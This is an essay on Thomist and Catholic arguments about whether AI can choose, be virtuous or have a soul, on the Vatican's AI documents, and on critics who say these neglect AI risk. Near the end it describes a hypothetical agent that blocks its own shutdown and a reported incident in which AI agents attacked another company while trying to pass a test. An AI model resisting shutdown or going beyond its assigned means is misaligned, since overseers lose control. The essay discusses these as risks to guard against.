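In a question on choice, available in English at New Advent and CCEL, Aquinas considers whether animals choose. He compares them to clocks, and to an arrow that flies straight at its target as if it could reason, though the reason directing it is the archer's. He thinks that animals, even those people call prudent, neither reason nor choose, and that one sign of this is that all animals of one kind act alike. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, but this doesn't show that it chooses, because the variety usually comes from the program picking at random among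 likely next words.

In *Virtuous AI?*, Mariusz Tabaczek (2024) asks whether AI could at least have virtues. He starts with a thin definition of virtue as a stable disposition to use a power well, which perfects the agent that has it. A spelling program that learns from its users to handle irregular verbs might have a virtue in this sense.

The full Thomist account requires more. Understanding, an intellectual virtue, includes a grasp of first principles, such as that one should pursue good and avoid evil. Moral virtues also shape the emotions, so that a brave person feels fear in the right way. Aristotle required that virtuous people know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm character. Tabaczek therefore allows AI only "machine-based" virtues. His example is a medical system that plans a patient's therapy using information about the patient's condition and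 what would help that person flourish.

Some of his reasons are stronger than others. He suggests that a lack of emotion may rule out moral virtue, but he grants that one could call an angel virtuous even though angels have no bodily emotions. He also moves quickly from saying that human-like AI is "highly unlikely, if not entirely impossible" to saying that human virtues in AI are impossible in principle. The stronger conclusion depends on his view that AI systems are aggregates of parts whose goals come from outside, which repeats the artifact argument.

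To illustrate the account, suppose a hospital uses a program to rank patients in its emergency department. Its developers trained it on old records to predict who would die or need intensive care within a day. One night it ranks a forty-year-old man with chest pain first and a confused eighty-five-year-old woman ninth. The woman, whose confusion is caused by a severe infection, dies in the waiting room. In the old records, doctors had often mistaken such confusion for dementia, and the program learned that pattern.

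The program has something like prudence in the thin sense. It weighs competing claims on the staff's attention, and better records would improve it. But on the Thomist account it did not know that death would be bad for her. It minimised an error score, and only the staff understood that the score concerned people's deaths. It didn't choose to put her ninth, because it never considered her treatment as a good that it could pursue or neglect. It also had no commitment to justice, and would have ranked patients by their ability to pay just as smoothly if the managers had told it to.

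Responsibility therefore lies with people. The managers decided to use the program, the developers could have tested it on elderly patients, and a nurse may have seen that the woman was very ill and trusted the screen anyway. How much each is to blame depends on what they knew or should have found out. Aquinas's archer is an imperfect comparison, because nobody aimed at this result. The developers are more like the owner of a badly trained dog, who is at fault for carelessness despite not choosing whom it would bite. If no one could have foreseen the mistake, nobody is guilty of the woman's death, but the hospital must still fix the program.

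### Whether a machine could have a soul

Cutter, who teaches at the University of Notre Dame, accepts for the sake of argument that human beings have immaterial souls, and assumes that engineers will eventually build artificial general intelligence. He defines this as AI that matches human behaviour in almost every task and whose internal organisation loosely resembles the brain's. On those assumptions, he argues, people should have at least a middling credence, above about 0.25, that some AI systems will have souls, though he thinks it should be no more than middling. He defines a soul only as something immaterial that is the basis of abilities such as thought and is united to a physical system, which is meant to suit followers of Aristotle as well as Descartes.

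The first of his two arguments compares AI with aliens:

1. If we met aliens made of different material who behaved intelligently and whose internal organisation resembled ours, we should have at least a middling credence that they had souls, given that we do.
2. If so, we should have at least a middling credence that a similarly organised AI would have a soul.
3. So we should have at least a middling credence that such an AI would have a soul.

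Most people would accept premise 1 even if the aliens were made of green goo. To reject premise 2, someone has to find a property that is necessary for having a soul and that humans and the aliens share but the AI lacks. Cutter thinks none of the likely candidates gives grounds for confidence.

Life is an obvious candidate for the difference between the aliens and AI, but the aliens' chemistry may be nothing like ours. "Life" would then have to mean something general, such as growth, reproduction and the use of energy, and future AI might do all of these. If an Aristotelian defines a soul as a principle of life, Cutter is willing to call the immaterial thing a spirit instead. He responds to the appeal to natural origin with the example of an embryo made in a laboratory, which could still have a soul despite its artificial origin.

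Cutter responds to the claim that only a true substance can have a soul by asking how anyone would recognise such a substance. People would look for intelligent behaviour in the aliens, parts that work together towards goals, and abilities that develop in response to the surroundings. A future AI might show the same signs. He argues that the appeal to substance may explain what having a soul consists in, but does not help anyone find out which things have souls.

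Cutter also answers the objection that souls influence bodies, while physical causes explain everything a computer does. He replies that nobody has observed a soul's influence in a human brain either. He suggests a possible test: start two identical computers in the same physical state and give them the same inputs. If free will makes behaviour less predictable, different outputs would be evidence of souls, and matching outputs would be weaker evidence against them. For example, matching outputs should lower someone's credence that the machines have souls from one half to one third if they expected souls to produce different outputs in half of all cases.

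His other argument develops a suggestion by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In a 1950 paper, Turing considered the objection that machines cannot think because God gives souls only to human beings. Experience Machines' *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his reply at length. Turing did not accept the theology, but he argued that the objection restricts God's power. God could give an elephant a soul if he wished, and would presumably give it a suitable brain too. The same might be true of a machine. Its builders would no more usurp God's power than parents do, because both provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

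Cutter turns this into an argument:

1. Any physical system that is fit to have a soul has one.
2. A machine with a human-like organisation would be fit to have a soul.
3. So such a machine would have a soul.

A system is fit to have a soul if it can cooperate with what the soul does. The human body supplies detailed information about its surroundings, can express fine differences of thought in speech and movement, and has a memory that works like a scratch pad for reasoning. A rock has none of these features, which would explain why nobody expects rocks to have souls. The features concern organisation, not material, so a computer could have them too. Cutter admits that premise 1 is speculative. He also admits that premise 2 may fail if a soul with free will needs a body whose behaviour is not fully determined, because a digital computer's behaviour practically is fully determined.

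If he is right, Catholics who oppose abortion on the ground that a fetus may be a person would have to ask whether they may switch off, copy or sell a machine that may have a soul. Cutter points out that the same reasoning forbids a hunter to shoot when he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the movement in a bush is a person. One reader of the Experience Machines post asked whether these Catholics would have to forbid building such machines at all, just as they oppose cloning and IVF.

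Thomists can object to how Cutter frames the question. Country Squire Magazine's *Does Orac Have a Soul?* (2026) calls it a Cartesian error to imagine a soul and a body existing separately and then ask how engineers might join them. Candace Vogler explains in *The Intellectual Animal* (2024) that, for Aquinas, the soul keeps an organism a single being throughout its life. If God gave a computer a rational soul, that soul would make all its matter into one living thing. The chips would no longer be separate objects, and the result would no longer be a computer.

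The charge of Cartesianism goes too far, since Thomists also believe that God creates each human soul directly and that it survives death. Justin Onyeukaziri, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience Research*, even thinks that only a Platonist can consistently defend a soul that exists by itself. But Thomists can still say that Cutter has left the body out of his account of fitness. In a passage quoted in Aquinas Online's *Robots*, Aquinas denies that a statue could be alive. He argues that understanding in mortal creatures requires sensation, sensation requires touch, and touch requires an organ with a balance of qualities that stone, wax and metal lack. His physiology is out of date, but the general point does not depend on it. If human souls need living organs to know anything, a machine could match the brain's organisation and still not be fit to have a human soul.

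This suggests the best Thomist answer to the comparison with aliens. If the aliens feed, heal and grow from within, they are organisms, whatever they are made of. Cutter is right that intelligent behaviour would not distinguish an organism from an artifact. But people build computers, so they know far more about them than they would about the aliens. A chip works just as well in another machine, and engineers can move a program to new hardware or run it in several places at once, so it is hard to say which body the soul would be the form of. These are good reasons for a credence well below 0.25 for present computers, but they would be weaker against a machine that grew and repaired its own body.

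Augros argues from the Catechism that AI has no spiritual soul because God, rather than Google, creates every spiritual soul. The conclusion does not follow, because children have souls even though their parents don't create them.

A Thomist who grants that God could give a rational soul to the matter of a machine concedes that neither silicon nor a laboratory origin rules out personhood. The claim that no machine is a person then means only that anything God ensouled would no longer be a machine, which does little to help someone judge whether a particular system has a soul. The Thomist can still maintain that programming never produces a soul and that there is no sign that God has given one to a computer. In the National Catholic Register's *No, AI Doesn’t Have a Soul*, Augros says that if AIs had souls, "we should talk about baptizing them".

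## The Vatican's statements and the criticism that they neglect AI risk

The Vatican has issued two major statements on AI. In January 2025, two of its departments published *Antiqua et nova*, which compares artificial with human intelligence, with the approval of Pope Francis. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching) that covers work, education and war as well as AI. Both documents deny that machines think or bear moral responsibility, but they argue for this only briefly because their main purpose is to guide how people build and use AI. Some critics think this denial has led the Church, and Leo in particular, to neglect AI risk, the danger that highly capable systems act against human interests or escape human control.

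### *Antiqua et nova*

The Vatican dated the note 28 January, the feast of Aquinas. Most of the note's claims about machines have close parallels in Thomism or personalism.

| Paragraphs | Claim | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | AI can perform tasks but cannot think | Feser's distinction between intelligence and its results |
| 14 | Intellect and reason are two ways in which one power works | Aquinas, whom the note quotes |
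| 16–20 | Human beings are a unity of body and soul, made for communion with others | Aquinas on the soul as form, and personalism |
| 31–33 | AI lacks the bodily and social experience that forms human intelligence | The same two sources |
| 39, 44 | Only human beings are moral agents | Aquinas on voluntary action |
| 59 | AI is "a tool, not a person" | The conclusion of both traditions |

In paragraph 11 the Vatican objects to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The test considers only whether the responses are appropriate, not how the machine produces them. In a footnote the Vatican accepts that machines do "calculative thinking", as opposed to critical thinking. In another it says that even a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature".

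The Vatican gives a moral reason for distinguishing human intelligence from AI in paragraph 34. If people equate human intelligence with what AI does, they may come to value one another for the work they can do. An unborn child or an unconscious patient would then seem worth less.

The philosophical reasons are less developed. Paragraph 13 mentions the power to abstract the natures of things, but the Vatican does not follow Aquinas in arguing that this power must be immaterial, nor does it use Ross's argument about determinacy. It quotes Aquinas on intellect and reason to show that human intelligence is richer than performing tasks. Someone who thinks machines will one day have both intellect and reason could easily accept this.

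The Vatican's note relies more on the body and on relationships. It argues that people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in ways that no device working only with data can match. This describes human intelligence well, but it is a weak reason for denying that machines think at all, since in Catholic teaching angels think without bodies. Engineers can also give an AI system cameras and limbs. The Vatican could answer that a robot's body is not a living body, but that would return to the argument about substances and artifacts, which the note does not make. The note does call AI an artifact in paragraph 105, but as part of a warning against idolatry.

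The note also varies in whether it limits its claims to current AI. Paragraph 30 compares human intelligence with "current AI systems", and paragraph 32 states that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. Those phrases alone would leave open that a later system might do both. But the footnote on AGI rules out real intelligence in any future machine, and paragraph 61 denies that any AI application can genuinely experience empathy. The Vatican was probably being cautious about machines' future abilities, though it was certain about their nature. If so, "currently" doesn't belong in a sentence about moral discernment, which the Vatican holds only a person can have.

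### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV (2026) begins his discussion of AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* by warning that statements about AI quickly go out of date and that even its designers understand only part of how it works (paragraph 98). He says that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, because they create a framework in which the intelligence grows rather than design every detail. He adds that the systems' internal representations remain unknown.

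In paragraph 99 he is much more confident. He writes that AI imitates some functions of human intelligence, often faster than people can perform them, but has no experiences, body or conscience. It does not know "from within" what love or work means. It does not understand what it produces, because it lacks the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He says that what developers call learning is a statistical adjustment to data and feedback, without inner growth.

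Most of this is closer to Wojtyła than to Aquinas. Leo contrasts statistical adjustment with the experience of people who change through choices, mistakes and forgiveness, much as personalists contrast training with self-determination. His explanation of why AI doesn't understand is harder to fit into Thomism. Feser would say that AI lacks concepts, while Leo mentions its lack of feelings and relationships. It isn't obvious why something without feelings could not understand a proof.

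In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, sees some tension between the two paragraphs, though perhaps not a contradiction. He has a point, because Leo makes claims about whether AI understands and what its learning amounts to, and these seem to depend at least partly on the inner workings that Leo has just called unknown. A Thomist can accept both paragraphs, since one can know that a computer is an artifact without knowing what goes on inside it, but Leo does not argue from what kind of thing a computer is.

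### What the critics say

In *RTMH*, a long commentary on the encyclical, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that paragraph 99 rules out AI ever being a mind, mostly without argument. He thinks Leo implies that AI "is and will always be a mere tool", and so avoids having to discuss existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

However, Leo does not write "always". Paragraph 99 is in the present tense and directly follows a warning that statements about AI quickly become outdated. Mowshowitz's reading is still a reasonable inference, because Leo never discusses AGI or suggests that a later system might be different. But the encyclical does not explicitly apply the denial to future machines, as the Vatican's 2025 note did.

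Mowshowitz also quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who called the encyclical's "axiomatic denial of AI cognition" a "punt of the highest order", meaning that Leo had put off the hardest question. Ball later explained that he did not want the Pope to credit AI with a soul or feelings, but wanted the Church to consider what people should do when they are no longer the smartest beings on the planet, by many reasonable definitions of "smart". This criticism is better than his first because a Thomist can accept it without changing any view about the soul.

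Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) also faults Leo for not discussing AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. Leo recommends retraining for people who lose their jobs, for example, which may help if unemployment is limited but not if AI companies automate as much work as they hope to. The article likens the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022 because of its attention to biased algorithms and water use.

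Häggström welcomes much of the encyclical, including Leo's concern about concentrated power, but thinks its worst flaw is that it contains no discussion of a superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with human survival. He suspects that paragraph 99 explains the omission, since someone who believes that AI only imitates intelligence may easily assume that it could never challenge humanity. This is a guess, and Leo may instead have wanted to avoid predictions because popes write encyclicals to last. One reader of Transformer's article defended him by arguing that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue or level off, so warnings that sound exaggerated could do harm. But a pope can discuss a danger without predicting it, and Leo stresses how fast AI is changing.

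He does propose measures that would reduce some AI risk. He rejects letting AI systems make lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions, and he calls for an international framework to curb the technological arms race and for politics capable of "slowing things down". In paragraph 107 he adds that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. This concern is fair, but it assumes that developers can give an AI system the values they choose, which they cannot yet do reliably. Much of the worry about AI risk comes from that failure.

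The critics' complaint about the encyclical does not apply to *Antiqua et nova*, as Transformer acknowledges. Paragraph 101, in a section on warfare, reports some researchers' fear that AI could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and says this danger "demands serious attention". It presents the danger as a short step from autonomous weapons. Paragraph 102 calls misuse by malicious people the more immediate and pressing concern, because AI, like any tool, extends human power, and people have misused power in the past. That history is a good reason to fear misuse, but it is a reason to consider loss of control less pressing only if AI can never be more than an extension of its users. The belief that AI is only a tool therefore affects how the Vatican ranks the dangers, though it does not stop the Vatican from mentioning them.

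### Whether a machine without an intellect could be dangerous

The inference that Häggström suspects would run roughly as follows:

1. No machine has an intellect.
2. Only something with an intellect could seriously threaten humanity or escape human control.
3. So no machine could do either.

Thomists defend premise 1, but their arguments do not support premise 2. To be dangerous in this way, a system has to pursue goals competently, which means reliably producing a certain result and finding ways around obstacles. It does not have to understand the result. For example, a chess program on Feser's account does not understand what winning is, but it still beats every human player.

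Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to keep its servers running. The agent's training has rewarded it for completing tasks, and the servers are more likely to fail if someone switches the agent off. It might therefore block attempts to switch it off, without fearing death or knowing what a company is. Its engineers could not appeal to its conscience, since both Vatican documents deny that it has one, so the Thomist view of machines is, if anything, a reason to worry more about such a system.

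The arguments from universals and determinacy contain no predictions about how well machines will perform, so they can't be used to defend premise 2 on the grounds that machines without intellects will always perform too poorly to be dangerous. Menuge did predict limits on performance, but one of the main predictions has already failed.

The American statistician William Briggs comes close to inferring that AI is not dangerous because it has no soul. His blog post *AI Does Not Pose A Challenge To Christianity*, which is older than today's AI models, discusses a magazine article that quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that AI could redesign itself ever faster and "spell the end of the human race". Briggs answers that Hawking and others like him are wrong, because computers only do what people program them to do and do not have souls. He may have meant only to deny that machines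 will become conscious, since his main subject is whether AI threatens Christian theology, and the article had introduced Hawking's warning as a worry about conscious machines. But the warning he quotes is about what machines might do, and their lack of a soul does not answer it.

His remark about programming is more relevant, since a machine that did only what people told it to would be easier to control. One reader replied that simple rules can produce behaviour nobody could predict. Another answered that a digital computer given the same inputs always produces the same outputs. Both are right, but the first point matters more for safety, because engineers may not know what a system will do until they run it.

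Augros accepts the same view of the soul but draws a better conclusion. In the National Catholic Register, he argues that no AI system will ever think or choose, but adds that a simulated mind can have real effects "for good or ill". He compares it to a thermostat, which turns on the heating without being aware of the cold. The example shows why a system's effects need not depend on an inner life. Augros also warns that people may choose to let machines take over roles that properly belong to persons.

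Feser's views on the danger are harder to establish. In 2019 he reviewed *The AI Delusion*, by the economist Gary Smith, for City Journal, and announced the review in a blog post, *Review of Smith's The AI Delusion* (2019). He began the review by granting that AI may become more dangerous as it advances. Both men worried that people would trust stupid machines. For example, a computer searching a large database might find that temperatures in an obscure Australian town rise and fall with American share prices. Because it has no concept of weather or shares, it could not tell that this was a coincidence. Feser concluded that the real danger is not that machines will become smarter than people but that they will always be "infinitely dumber".

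Misplaced trust in statistics is a real danger, but it does not rule out the other one. The review also predates ChatGPT, and some of its examples are out of date. Feser agreed with Smith that a computer would miss the theme of a story about betrayal if the word "betrayal" did not appear in it, but current language models can easily identify such a theme. His 2026 reply to the *Nature* article is a better guide to what his position now implies. It treats improved performance as improved simulation, and a simulation could become good enough to be dangerous.

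In paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican states that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people have assigned to them, although it adds that people's control may weaken as the systems learn more independently. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the research institute METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company while trying to get past a test of hacking ability. People had set the test, so in a sense the agents were pursuing an assigned goal, but by means that the assignment did not include. The claim in paragraph 45 is therefore true only if "ultimately" covers whatever a system does on the way to its goal. A system pursuing an assigned goal can still be unsafe, although knowing where the goal came from helps to decide who is responsible.

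### Catholic arguments for controlling superintelligence

Several Catholic writers had taken the danger seriously before Leo published the encyclical. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, denies that any algorithm could have a soul or moral agency. He still calls the prospect of building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable. He would not allow anyone to develop superintelligence without sufficient oversight, a broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and clear public consent. He also calls for binding treaties enforced by independent bodies.

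Benanti's article is good evidence that people can deny machines a soul without neglecting AI risk. One reader who agreed with most of it still worried that its talk of a "divine spark" might lead people to conclude that AI could never be creative enough to be dangerous, even though nobody knows exactly what souls do. The reader was also wary of ruling out rights for AI altogether, which resembles Cutter's concern about machines that may have souls. Benanti does not draw the conclusion about creativity, but a Catholic writer could prevent the misunderstanding by stating plainly that a machine may exceed human abilities without having a soul.

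The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026) discusses AGI at more length. Gaine, who defended the comparison of God with an artificer, helped to draft it. The commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, warns in paragraph 38 that AGI could have "profound consequences that risk escaping human control". People might then ask AI to manage the problems it had caused, and the process could become irreversible. In paragraph 41 the commission criticises the race to build AGI for a lack of caution. It also writes in paragraph 36 that AI systems manage their development objectives independently, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Antiqua et nova* that people assign the goals.

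*Almost a Blasphemy* (2026), a Commonweal article reprinted by Catholic Outlook, offers a different reading, in which the theologians fear only that people might come to believe that AI can or should replace or surpass humanity, not that it actually might. This fits much of the document, whose main targets are philosophies of improving or moving beyond human nature. It fits paragraph 38 less well, because the loss of control there is a real event rather than a mistaken belief. Even there, the theologians expect it to happen where people have deliberately weakened or abandoned parts of their own intelligence. They do not consider a system that escapes control even though its makers were paying attention.

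Before the encyclical appeared, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, observed in Compact that the Vatican had put little emphasis on catastrophic risk. He hoped that Leo would help create a taboo against superintelligence like the one against human cloning, which the Church and many other institutions opposed around the turn of the millennium. Jones credits the resulting mixture of campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements with restraining most governments, entrepreneurs and scientists for twenty years.

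The comparison is useful because the Church could oppose cloning without showing that it would succeed or denying that a clone would have a soul. Superintelligence would be harder to stop. Cloning a human is a fairly definite act, but Jones admits that people disagree about what superintelligence is, and companies approach it by improving products they already sell.
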